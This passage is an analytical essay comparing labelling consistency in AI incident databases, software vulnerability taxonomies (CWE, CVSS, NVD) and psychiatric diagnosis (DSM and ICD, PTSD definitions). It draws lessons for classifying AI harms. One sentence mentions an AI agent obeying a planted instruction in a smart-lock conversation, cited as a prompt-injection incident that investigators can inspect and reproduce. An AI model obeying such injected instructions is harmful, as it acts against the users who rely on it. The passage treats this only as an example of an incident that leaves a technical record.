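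Popchanovska and colleagues found a similar pattern when labelling how organisations respond to incidents. The pooled Jaccard index was 0.76 between their model and one annotator, 0.81 between the model and the other annotator, and 0.66 between the two annotators. A model can agree with each person more than they agree with each other if their habits differ and its labels fall somewhere between theirs. They conclude that the model's differences from people are within the normal range of human interpretation. That is reasonable for the average incident, but the model could still make repeated mistakes in a rare category without changing the average much.

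Comparisons like these are informative only if people choose their labels before seeing the model's. In *RiskNet* (2026), a language model labelled 2,285 incidents. Two experts then independently reviewed each incident's labels and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. If each expert had changed a random tenth of the model's labels, both would have kept the model's label on 81% of incidents, even if the model had chosen its labels at random. The experts were probably far more careful than that, but their agreement can't show how often they would have chosen those labels on their own.

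Stable labels are still valuable for tracking trends, and MIT plans to relabel the whole archive when it changes models, so that differences between models aren't mistaken for changes in the incidents. But even a constant error can create a false trend. Suppose a model always files 30% of frauds under disinformation. In a year with 100 incidents of each, it would count 130 cases of disinformation. If frauds rose to 300 the next year and disinformation stayed at 100, it would count 190, a false increase of 46%.

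## What has software security learned from classifying vulnerabilities?

Shared definitions help, but they don't make people label software flaws consistently. Security researchers have classified flaws since the 1970s, and much of the field now uses one catalogue with detailed rules for choosing a label. Organisations still often give the same flaw different labels. Most of these differences are about how specific the label should be, and few labels are plainly wrong. Severity ratings are much less consistent than labels.

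### One flaw, several classes

In the 1970s, two American research projects, Protection Analysis and RISOS, classified security flaws in operating systems. Researchers at Purdue University later classified faults in Unix, and Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) describe a prototype database for storing the faults.

Bishop and Bailey (1996) reviewed these efforts in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*. They wanted a taxonomy of flaws to work as it does in biology, where two animals of the same species always end up in the same groups. Researchers could then count the flaws in each class and see where to focus. But Bishop and Bailey showed that each of two security flaws could go into several classes under every scheme they reviewed. The class depended on the level of abstraction and on whose point of view the classifier took.

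A flaw in xterm, a Unix program that provides a command line in a window, fits at least four of the Protection Analysis classes. The program could save a record of the session to a file the user chose. Because it ran with full system privileges, it checked that the user was allowed to write to that file before opening it. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to the system's password file, and xterm would write to that instead.

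| Point of view | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| xterm | The file behind the name changed after the check | Improper change |
| Attacker's program | It could delete the link between the name and the original file | Improper deallocation or deletion |
| Operating system | Checking and opening should have been a single step | Improper indivisibility |
| Operating system, more abstractly | One program read a directory while another was altering it | Improper sequencing |

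All four descriptions are true. Two teams that preferred different points of view would get different counts for each class, even if both understood the flaw perfectly.

Bishop's own solution, in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, was to break each vulnerability into "primitive conditions" instead of looking for a single class. All of the conditions must hold for an attack to work. For xterm, they would include the gap between checking and opening the file, and the attacker's ability to change what the file name refers to during that gap. Removing either condition would prevent the attack. *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006) arranges such conditions in a tree with several levels of abstraction, so a vulnerability can belong to several classes without ambiguity. An incident record that lists both the disabled brake and the commercial pressure behind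 the Uber crash takes much the same approach.

### How CWE chooses between true descriptions

Most of the industry instead agreed on rules for choosing one description. MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness in software and hardware. A weakness is a general type of mistake, and a vulnerability is a case of it in a particular product. The catalogue has four levels of abstraction, shown here for one family of memory errors.

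| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | Improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer |
| Base | Out-of-bounds write |
| Variant | Heap-based buffer overflow |

MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* addresses the level of abstraction by telling people to choose a base or variant entry whenever possible, and a class only if nothing more specific is accurate. It addresses the point of view by telling them to label the cause of a vulnerability rather than its result. For example, if missing authentication lets an attacker gain privileges, the label should be "missing authentication", not "gain privileges".

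Every entry also states whether using it as a label is allowed, allowed after careful review, discouraged or prohibited. MITRE prohibits using categories that only group related weaknesses as labels. It provides worked examples and advises people to check their choice with a colleague whose skills and experience differ slightly from their own.

These rules make the xterm flaw much easier to label. CWE's base entry "Race Condition Enabling Link Following" describes it almost exactly. Without them, someone might reasonably have chosen either the broader entry for race conditions or the entry for following links.

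CWE also arranges its entries into several "views". One groups about 400 weaknesses by concepts familiar to software developers, another covers about 100 hardware weaknesses, and a third, for researchers, puts every weakness under ten pillars. An entry keeps its number in every view, so a developer and a researcher can compare their labels without a crosswalk. Separate AI taxonomies have no shared numbering, so comparing their labels requires one.

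A view can still lose detail if it leaves entries out. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, uses a view with only about 130 weaknesses. That view has no entry for heap-based buffer overflow, so the NVD files such flaws under the parent entry, "out-of-bounds write". If the program read beyond its memory and wrote nothing, the broader label is wrong.

### How often do the labels differ?

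NVD and the software company Red Hat both label vulnerabilities with CWE entries. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr, 2024) found that their labels differed for 44.3% of the vulnerabilities that both had labelled. In one example, NVD chose "out-of-bounds write" and Red Hat chose the broader class above it. An exact comparison counts this as a disagreement, even though every out-of-bounds write also belongs to the broader class. The paper also points out that Red Hat considers only its own products, while NVD considers every affected product.

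Telling vague labels from wrong ones requires looking at the evidence. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*. They built a tool from several language models that reads the description of a vulnerability, the security notice and the code change that fixed it, and picks a CWE entry. If that entry differs from NVD's label, another model checks whether NVD's label is also defensible. They did not train the tool on NVD's labels, because it would have learned any mistakes in them.

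| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The tool and NVD chose the same label | 49.7% |
| Different labels that overlap, both defensible | 25.0% |
| NVD's label defensible on another reading | 6.4% |
| The evidence contradicts NVD's label | 3.6% |
| The tool was wrong and NVD was right | 15.3% |

NVD was right in both the top and bottom rows, which together come to 65%, and most of its other labels were defensible. Two researchers checked all 564 labels that the tool had flagged as contradicting the evidence and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8% of the whole collection. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the judging model caught 42 of 50 known errors in a test and was instructed to be fair to alternative readings.

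The most common error, at 23% of those confirmed, was labelling the consequence instead of the cause. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption method requires to be unique, which helped attackers recover a secret key. NVD labelled this "exposure of sensitive information", although CWE has an entry for this kind of reuse. MITRE warns against this mistake in its guidance, so the written rule was not enough to prevent it. More than 16% of NVD's labels were entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits.

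Simple corrections would fix few of the errors. The 434 wrong labels involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right entries, and in about 80% of cases the right entry belonged to a different family of weaknesses. Merging similar entries would therefore remove many disagreements about detail but few outright errors. NVD's labels were also no more exact for critical vulnerabilities than for medium-severity ones, so people apparently don't label the most dangerous flaws more carefully.

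The share of labels that matched the tool's choice varied widely by reporting organisation. It was 84% for the security company Wordfence and 39% for Red Hat. Nong and colleagues suggest using the reporting organisation as a guide to how far to trust a label. But Wordfence specialises in WordPress, a system for building websites, where many flaws are cross-site scripting, a type that is easy to recognise. The tool and NVD chose the same label for 89% of the flaws that NVD placed in that category, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of flaws each organisation reports rather than its skill.

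In Help Net Security's interview *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CWE project at MITRE, says that organisations are using fewer overly abstract labels. Nong and colleagues found no such improvement in exact matches, which were at 51% for vulnerabilities from 2017 and 49% for those from 2026. Both can be true because Summers was describing the data behind MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, which isn't limited to open-source software with public fixes. Summers also warns that language models trained on bad labels repeat them "faster and at scale".

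### Severity scores are less consistent

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on the answers to a set of questions. Security teams use these scores to help decide what to fix first. Version 3.1 has eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network and whether the attack requires a victim to do something. According to the official specification, the result should not depend on who does the scoring.

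*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 196 people who used CVSS in their work. Each person scored three common types of vulnerability and one "security deficiency", a missing protection that doesn't by itself allow an attack. The study focused on three questions that experts had called troublesome.

| Question and vulnerability | Most common answer | Approximate share |
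|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? Malicious file in Google Chrome | Over a network | 70% |
| Where does the attack come from? Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | Locally | 60% |
| Must the victim act? Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes | 76% |
| Must the victim act? Stored cross-site scripting | Yes | 58% |
| Does the effect spread beyond the vulnerable component? Five vulnerabilities | No | 60% for each |

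In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the victim usually has to click a malicious link. In the stored form, the code is already on the page and runs when anyone visits. The official examples treat visiting the page as an action by the victim, but 42% of participants didn't choose that answer.

Participants had even more trouble with the question about spread, which CVSS calls "scope". One of them wrote that if you ask ten people about scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". For both kinds of cross-site scripting the official answer is "yes", but most participants got it wrong.

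Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original vulnerabilities again. Of those 59 people, 68% gave at least one of the two a different severity level, such as "high" instead of "medium", and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Ratings changed almost as often for ordinary vulnerabilities as for security deficiencies. But Wunder and colleagues had chosen ordinary vulnerabilities that people scored less consistently in the main survey, so ratings of a typical vulnerability might change less often.

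Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how many answers were correct. People who used the official documents while scoring did better, by about 0.4 standard deviations, yet around 30% of participants had never read them. The documents may not explain the difference, because careful people may be more likely to consult them. The correct answers also came largely from the official examples, which favours people who use the documents, though that is fair if the aim is for everyone to give the same answer.

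According to the paper's summary, 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent and 80% still found it useful. But in the detailed results, three quarters agreed that CVSS is useful for managing vulnerabilities, and almost half agreed that it has "too much inconsistency". The 85% probably comes from the overwhelming majority who agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. CVSS can be both inconsistent and useful, since a rough score can help a team sort thousands of flaws even if another team would have scored many of them differently.

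Real databases show similar disagreement. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared NVD's scores with those from vendors and other organisations that report vulnerabilities. The scores conflicted for 26,931 of 43,997 vulnerabilities, or 61%. This probably overstates the overall rate, because NVD may leave an organisation's score alone when it has no objection. Counting every score NVD left alone as agreement would lower the rate to about 37%.

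In some conflicts, both scores are right. A company may ship software with extra protection turned on by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit in its version, so it gives the flaw a lower score than NVD does. Other conflicts come from missing information. Microsoft often used the same description for several vulnerabilities. In 159 groups of vulnerabilities, the descriptions, CWE labels and products all matched, yet Microsoft's scores differed within 75 of the groups and NVD's differed within 62. The vulnerabilities may have differed in ways that Microsoft knew about, but an outsider couldn't tell from the public record.

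Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved since 2025. Before then, 48% of organisations typically differed from NVD on at least one of the eight answers, compared with 16% afterwards. They suggest longer descriptions may have helped. However, vulnerabilities that NVD didn't score count as agreement in these figures, so the apparent improvement could also mean that NVD is scoring fewer itself.

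### Did version 4 of CVSS fix this?

FIRST, the international association of security teams that maintains CVSS, released version 4 in November 2023. The new version replaced several of the questions people had found hardest. Instead of judging Scope, scorers now rate the effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems separately. The question of whether the victim must act now has three answers: no, passively (as when someone visits an infected page) or actively. Version 4 also splits the question of how difficult an attack is into one about defences the attacker must overcome and one about conditions that must already exist.

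These changes address sources of confusion, but they don't guarantee agreement. Zhang and colleagues report that after version 4 came out, FIRST's working group spent several more meetings clarifying the question about the victim, and revised its guide. They say this was partly because of cross-site scripting. Both their study and the survey by Wunder and colleagues used version 3.1, so neither shows whether people score more consistently with version 4.

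### What could AI taxonomies borrow?

AI taxonomies could use decision rules like CWE's for cases where several labels are true. For example, if an incident database records harms and their sources separately, as Gipiškis and colleagues propose, its rule could be that coders choose the earliest known failure as the source. Worked examples should focus on borderline cases, such as an election deepfake that could be either disinformation or targeted manipulation. The errors in NVD suggest that people will sometimes ignore such rules, so a database would also need to check labels and reject those its guidance prohibits.

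Disagreements would be easier to interpret if each label had an explicit level of abstraction. If one coder chooses "fraud" and another chooses "voice-clone fraud", a database could record that the first label is broader instead of counting a plain mismatch. The 44.3% disagreement between NVD and Red Hat would be more informative if it were split into differences in breadth and plain mismatches.

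A named authority is useful for maintaining definitions, but it shouldn't automatically have the final word on each case. Nong and colleagues describe a login flaw for which the reporting organisation chose the right CWE entry and NVD added a wrong one. In another case, the record had the correct label from the start, and NVD added an unsupported one three days later. NVD keeps a history of these changes, so the researchers could trace where the errors came from.

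Publishing disagreements also helps outsiders find problems. NVD displays other organisations' labels beside its own and grades how often they match. Its *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) lists 25 matches out of 42, or 59.5%, for VulnCheck, a security company, and gives a reason for each mismatch. The reasons aren't always convincing. NVD replaced "cross-site scripting" with "cross-site request forgery" because a "more specific" option was available, although the second isn't a type of the first. Readers can notice this only because NVD publishes both labels and its reason. However, organisations that are graded may learn to copy NVD's habits, which would raise the match rate without making the labels more accurate.

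All of this evidence comes from observing a system that already has these features, so it can't show how much each one contributes. Clear instructions have the strongest support, because people did better with a rubric in Aiken's experiment on classifying AI systems.

### AI harms are often harder to inspect

Software vulnerability labels can be checked against the code and how it behaves when run. NVD labelled a flaw in the text editor Vim as an out-of-bounds write, based on a description that mentioned only a "heap buffer overflow". But the output of a testing tool, which anyone can run again, showed that the program had read past the end of its memory. The code change that fixed the flaw confirmed this, so the correct label was out-of-bounds read.

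Even in software, checking a classification isn't always possible or conclusive. Nong and colleagues studied only open-source vulnerabilities with a public fix, so their error rate may not apply to closed products. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts to score a vulnerability in runC, a tool for running isolated programs, after they had carried out a real attack on it. The analysts rated the privileges an attacker would need as high, but the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and three software companies had all rated them as low or none.

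Many AI incidents leave much less to inspect. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the developer may retrain the model or add a filter, but neither change shows why the model gave that advice. A single rejection letter can't show whether a recruitment tool discriminates, because the evidence is in how the tool treats many applicants. For harms such as a loss of trust in the news, people may disagree about whether AI was a cause. Better instructions can help coders label such cases more consistently, but can't confirm that the labels are right. The coders' position is closer to that of psychiatrists, who usually have no physical test to confirm a diagnosis.

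Software security is also a weak guide to rating the severity of AI incidents. CVSS mainly measures technical effects, such as whether an attacker can read or change data, and Wunder and colleagues note that it has been criticized for not accounting for consequences for human life. Those consequences are often what an AI incident database most needs to rate. Raters would have to compare financial loss with psychological harm, and they could agree on the facts but still disagree about which is worse.

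Software security is a better guide for AI incidents that leave a technical record. When an AI agent obeys a planted instruction, as in the smart-lock conversation from GuardZoo, investigators can read the instruction, examine the agent's log and try the attack again. They can then check whether the incident was prompt injection, even if they disagree about how serious it was.

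## What has medicine learned from classifying disorders?

Psychiatrists have studied their own disagreements over diagnosis since the 1950s, and they still disagree often. Written criteria probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because the trials that measured agreement had such different designs. Psychiatry has two official definitions of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and researchers have applied both to the same people. Depending on the sample, between 44% and 67% of the people who met at least one definition met both.

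In most of medicine, doctors can check a diagnosis against something other than symptoms. Tuberculosis and lung cancer can cause almost identical symptoms, but only tuberculosis is caused by the tubercle bacillus. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, point out that psychiatrists still have to define most disorders by their symptoms, as most doctors did 200 years ago.

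### How disagreement led to written criteria

About fifty years ago, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. Anyone comparing the two countries' hospital statistics could have mistaken a difference in labelling for a difference in illness. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss re-analysed earlier studies and reported kappas of 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for mood disorders (recounted in Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, 2026). They concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

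Spitzer later led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It gave explicit criteria for each disorder and ranked some disorders above others. If a patient met the criteria for both schizophrenia and generalised anxiety disorder, for example, schizophrenia took precedence. The kappas reported from the manual's field trials were much higher, including 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.83 for mood disorders.

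Those figures probably overstate the improvement. Reed, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses*, note that the trials reported agreement only on groups of disorders. Two clinicians who chose different mood disorders would therefore count as agreeing, as would two coders who chose different subdomains of the same MIT domain if we compared only domains. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report that many individual diagnoses had fewer than six patients. For a third of the patients, both clinicians also rated the same interview, so differences in what the patient told each clinician could not cause disagreement.

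Kendell and Jablensky credit explicit criteria with dramatically improving diagnostic agreement, at least in research where clinicians followed a structured interview. But Boberg and colleagues report that in earlier studies of criteria and structured interviews, agreement improved for some disorders but not others.

### Two clinicians, two interviews

Regier and colleagues tested the proposed criteria for DSM-5, the manual's 2013 edition, under conditions closer to everyday practice. At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They then used a computerised checklist to record which criteria the patient met. The researchers deliberately included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

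The table compares some of the resulting kappas with the earlier ones.

| Disorder | 1974 review | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | Bipolar I 0.56, major depression 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | Generalised anxiety 0.20 |
| PTSD | | | 0.67 |
| Major neurocognitive disorder, such as dementia | | | 0.78 |

New wording can't explain the low score for major depression, because the criteria were the same in DSM-5 as in DSM-IV, the previous edition. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, who often watched the same videotaped interview. Regier and colleagues had expected lower agreement without those advantages, so the low score alone doesn't show that three decades of work on the criteria achieved nothing.

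They also suggest why clinicians agreed so much more on PTSD than on depression. Suppose a traumatised patient is sleeping badly, drinking heavily, anxious and low. One clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety, while the other diagnoses only PTSD because they think it explains all the symptoms. They agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, even though they may have noticed the same symptoms. Coders who are allowed to list several harms for one AI incident can disagree in the same way, because one lists every harm and another lists only the main one.

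DSM-III's ranking of disorders, under which a higher-ranked diagnosis could rule out a lower one, would have prevented some of these disagreements. Later editions removed much of the ranking after a large survey showed that it discarded valuable clinical information. Ranking the categories in an incident database would involve the same trade-off. A rule that fraud always takes precedence over privacy would make labels more consistent, but nobody could count the privacy breaches that led to fraud.

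The criteria for depression may also be too broad. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that the criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. Patients with depression also often have anxiety, and the DSM-5 team proposed a new diagnosis for the mixture. This gave clinicians two difficult boundaries to judge instead of one, and the diagnosis had a kappa of about zero in adults because they could not reliably separate it from depression or generalised anxiety.

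Agreement also varied between centres. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. For mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Most tests of AI incident labels have used a single team, and these results suggest that a second team could easily get a very different score.

Regier and colleagues rate the reliability of most of the diagnoses they tested as "good to very good", but they count any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 as good. Spitzer and Fleiss had accepted only values above 0.7. By that standard, only major neurocognitive disorder would pass among the 23 diagnoses with precise enough estimates.

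### Two clinicians, one interview

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the other main manual, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). To test the draft guidelines for its 11th revision, Reed and colleagues had 339 clinicians assess 1,806 patients at 28 centres in 13 countries. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a persistent form of low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

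These scores look much better than the DSM-5 ones, but in this study both clinicians attended the same interview. They heard the same answers, so they could disagree only about what the answers meant and how the guidelines applied. In the DSM-5 trials, which used separate interviews, clinicians could also disagree because a patient mentioned a symptom to only one of them, or because one asked more questions. Reed and colleagues chose a shared interview because they wanted to find faults in the guidelines while there was still time to fix them. They say that the two sets of results aren't comparable, and that the DSM-5 design arguably tests psychiatric diagnosis in general rather than the manual.

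*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reports a smaller study, of about 100 women, that measured agreement between two diagnoses made with the same interview. For one common diagnosis, kappa was 0.89 when the second diagnosis came from a recording of the first interview, but 0.69 when it came from a second interview. Some of the drop could reflect real changes in the women's symptoms between interviews.

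Most tests of AI incident labels resemble the shared interview, because the coders read the same reports. Their scores measure how consistently people apply a taxonomy to the same evidence. Two incident databases would probably agree less, because each organisation finds its own sources for an incident.

However, doctors often disagree even when they see identical evidence. Boberg and colleagues gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries, which makes their study the closest parallel to labelling AI incidents from reports. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30. Even after the researchers merged closely related diagnoses, which made agreement easier, two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Doctors with 15 or more years of experience did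 not agree with each other significantly more than those with under five.

At least 88% of the doctors gave the expected diagnosis for the cases of bipolar disorder, depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). But in one case that the researchers had written as schizophrenia, 41% chose OCD and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think many doctors fixed on the most noticeable symptoms, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. The doctors were using the ICD's 10th revision, which ranks schizophrenia above OCD, but many apparently didn't apply the ranking. Analysts made a similar mistake when they labelled the consequence of a software flaw instead of its cause, also despite a written rule.

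Boberg and colleagues are too pessimistic in suggesting that agreement of 0.48 may be close to an upper limit for routine practice. They reason that every doctor had the same well-chosen information. But four of the nine cases were on the schizophrenia spectrum, where disagreement was greatest, and nobody told the doctors to work through the criteria. The paper's comparison with earlier research also omits the ICD-11 field study, in which clinicians with real patients often agreed more. The result is stronger evidence of how well people agree when they label from general impressions, as busy volunteers for an incident database might.

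### Two definitions of PTSD

DSM-5 and ICD-11 define PTSD differently. The DSM-5 definition is meant to cover a wide range of reactions to trauma. The ICD-11 definition keeps only the core symptoms and leaves out those that also occur in depression. The table shows how many symptoms of each kind a person needs for a diagnosis.

| Kind of symptom | DSM-5 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing the event | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
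| Avoiding reminders | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Negative thoughts and mood | 2 of 7 | None |
| Heightened arousal or sense of threat | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

Neither the ICD-11 nor the DSM-5 definition of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) contains the other. Someone who has nightmares about a car crash, avoids driving and is constantly on guard, but has no other symptoms, meets only the ICD-11 definition. Someone who has distressing memories of the crash and many other symptoms, but no nightmares or flashbacks, may meet only the DSM-5 definition. A crosswalk should therefore record the two categories as partly overlapping, rather than treat them as equivalent because they share a name, an error known as the jingle fallacy.

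Pettrich, Nesterko and Glaesmer (2025), in *The prevalence of traumatic experiences and PTSD according to DSM-5 and ICD-11*, applied both definitions to a survey of 2,404 adults in Germany. Each definition identified 113 people, or 4.7%. But of the people who met at least one definition, only 48.68% met both, which gives these counts:

| | ICD-11: PTSD | ICD-11: no PTSD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
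| DSM-5: PTSD | 74 | 39 | 113 |
| DSM-5: no PTSD | 39 | 2,252 | 2,291 |
| Total | 113 | 2,291 | 2,404 |

Anyone who compared only the totals would think that the definitions agreed perfectly. Two incident databases could likewise each report 113 cases of disinformation even though a third of each database's cases were missing from the other. The reported kappa of 0.62 counts as "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, even though half of the people identified met only one definition.

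The German study is especially useful because it separates disagreement between schemes from disagreement between people. The researchers scored participants' answers to one questionnaire under both definitions. No clinician made a judgment, so the differences come entirely from the scoring rules. Those rules were approximate, though, because Pettrich and colleagues took the ICD-11 symptoms from a questionnaire written for DSM-5 and couldn't check how long the symptoms had lasted or how far they disrupted people's lives.

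Other studies have applied both definitions to the same people. In *PTSD or not PTSD?*, Hafstad, Thoresen and colleagues (2017) interviewed young survivors of the 2011 mass shooting on the Norwegian island of Utøya, and their parents, using a proposed version of the ICD-11 definition. In *A comparison of ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria of PTSD*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) surveyed two groups of Chinese students.

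| Sample | Met both | Met one only | Met neither | Share of those meeting either who met both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 74 | 78 | 2,252 | 49% |
| Utøya survivors | 26 | 19 | 280 | 58% |
| Survivors' parents | 14 | 18 | 419 | 44% |
| Chinese students after an earthquake | 47 | 23 | 1,131 | 67% |
| Chinese vocational students | 51 | 36 | 472 | 59% |

Which definition is broader depends on the sample. Among the Utøya parents, 15 people met only the DSM-5 definition and three met only the ICD-11 one. In *Posttraumatic stress disorder in disaster-exposed youth* (2025), 36 young people met the ICD-11 symptom criteria, including all 16 who met the DSM-5 criteria. A fixed rate for converting counts under one definition into counts under the other would therefore not work across samples. Anyone who calculated such a rate for two AI taxonomies from one set of incidents would have to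 check it again before using it on another.

Researchers can also mistake a difference between questionnaires for a difference between definitions. In *Are DSM-5 and ICD-11 posttraumatic stress disorder measures assessing the same construct?*, Alpay (2026) gave 483 Syrian refugees in Türkiye two PTSD questionnaires, one based on the DSM-5 definition and one on the ICD-11 definition. The DSM-5 scores correlated 0.79 with depression, and the ICD-11 scores 0.69. Alpay concludes that the DSM-5 questionnaire picks up broader distress. But when Alpay kept only the DSM-5 questions that matched ICD-11 symptoms, the correlation was still 0.79. If the extra mood symptoms in DSM-5 had caused the difference, removing them should have lowered the correlation. The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation.

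Changing a definition can also alter the number of recorded cases even when patients stay the same, so counts from before and after may not be comparable. *Clinical implications of the proposed ICD-11 PTSD diagnostic criteria* (2018) applied the old and new ICD criteria to 3,863 trauma survivors. The new criteria identified 47% to 57% fewer cases, depending on how long after the trauma people were assessed. People who met the new criteria had more severe symptoms on average, but those who met only the old criteria still had moderate PTSD.

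### Can both definitions be right?

Kendell and Jablensky argue that both definitions can be useful, but that they can't both be valid unless they identify almost the same people. They call a category based on symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours and from normality, so that few people fall in between. A category based on something more fundamental is valid if that feature clearly differs from those of similar conditions. Down's syndrome qualifies because of its extra chromosome 21, even though a few people have only part of the extra chromosome or have it in only some of their cells.

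A category is useful, on their account, if it provides worthwhile information about how a patient will fare, which treatments are likely to work, or what else tends to accompany the condition. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the user. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Different definitions of it can also suit different purposes. The DSM-IV definition predicted outcomes well, partly because it required the illness to have lasted for some time, while a much broader definition works better for studying inheritance.

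By this test, the partial overlap between the two PTSD definitions is a reason to doubt that either marks a natural boundary, but it is little help in judging which is more useful. When Hafstad and colleagues followed up the Utøya survivors and their parents a year later, neither definition was significantly better at predicting distress, impairment or life satisfaction. Different users could still reasonably prefer different definitions. According to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*, the WHO gave substantial weight to clinical usefulness and worldwide applicability, as well as scientific accuracy, when it wrote ICD-11.

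Keeping validity and usefulness apart prevents the common mistake of assuming that a category must correspond to something real because it appears in an official manual and has a precise definition. Kendell and Jablensky make this distinction, though Spitzer used "validity" for roughly what they call usefulness. One could object that their standard for validity is too strict. They concede that other branches of medicine don't generally use it, and that high blood pressure has no natural boundary either. They also admit that researchers have rarely done the studies needed to look for zones of rarity in psychiatry, so many diagnoses are unproven rather than disproven.

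People can make the same mistake with AI risk categories. "Misuse" can be a useful category if it prompts a company to check its customers, whether or not a natural gap separates misuse from accident. An incident with two labels also doesn't show that the categories are unsound. A patient can have both asthma and chronic bronchitis, because each has its own defining feature, and a scam that uses leaked medical records is clearly both a fraud and a privacy breach. The election deepfake is harder to classify, because coders could disagree about whether it is disinformation or targeted manipulation even if they had all the facts. If many incidents were like that, there would be no zone of rarity between the two categories, and better definitions could help coders draw the boundary consistently but couldn't make it a natural one.

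### Scores instead of categories

If symptoms vary continuously, clinicians could score patients instead of assigning them to categories. One such proposal, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), groups symptoms into narrow dimensions and those dimensions into broader ones. Depression, anxiety and PTSD all contribute to a broad "internalising" dimension, so a clinician would not have to decide which of the three a distressed patient had.

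Scores keep information that categories lose. The questionnaire in the German survey runs from 0 to 80, and one standard rule counts 31 or more as probable PTSD. Under this rule, patients who score 30 and 32 get different labels, while patients who score 32 and 80 get the same one. The threshold also has a large effect on the totals. When Pettrich and colleagues raised it from 33 to 38, the number of probable cases in Germany fell from 98 to 63.

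It is less clear that scores would make clinicians agree. The editorial on the DSM-5 trials points out that ratings of depression had a reliability above 0.6, far higher than the 0.28 for the diagnosis of major depression. But patients rated themselves twice, or parents rated their child twice, whereas two different clinicians made the diagnosis. People should agree with themselves more than with somebody else, so the comparison doesn't show that scores improve agreement between clinicians.

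The main objection to scores is that treatment requires decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. Kendell and Jablensky think most clinicians would struggle without categories, since so much knowledge about treatment and prognosis is organised by diagnosis. Regier and colleagues reply that clinicians already adjust treatment to the symptoms of patients who share a diagnosis. DSM-5 sometimes combines the two approaches. For alcohol use disorder, clinicians count how many of 11 symptoms a patient has, and the disorder is mild with two or three, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. Doctors similarly measure blood pressure on a scale and choose a cut-off for treatment.

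Recording a score also allows different thresholds for different decisions. A clinic screening for PTSD may want a low threshold, because an interview can later rule out false alarms. The same threshold can badly distort an estimate of how common the disorder is. In an example from Pettrich and colleagues, four people in a population of 1,000 have PTSD, and a test detects all four but wrongly flags a quarter of everyone else. The test therefore flags 253 people, an apparent rate of 25% instead of 0.4%. Similarly, a language model that searched an incident archive for a rare kind of catastrophe could find every real case and still exaggerate its frequency.

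An incident database could similarly record how many people an incident affected and how much money they lost, and let each regulator choose its own threshold for mandatory reporting. Regulators could then change their thresholds without anyone relabeling the archive. This works best for countable harms. Reviewers would still have to judge psychological harm and damage to public trust, and the two reviewers in MIT's pilot agreed only weakly on severity.

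## Do safety tests for the same category of harm agree?

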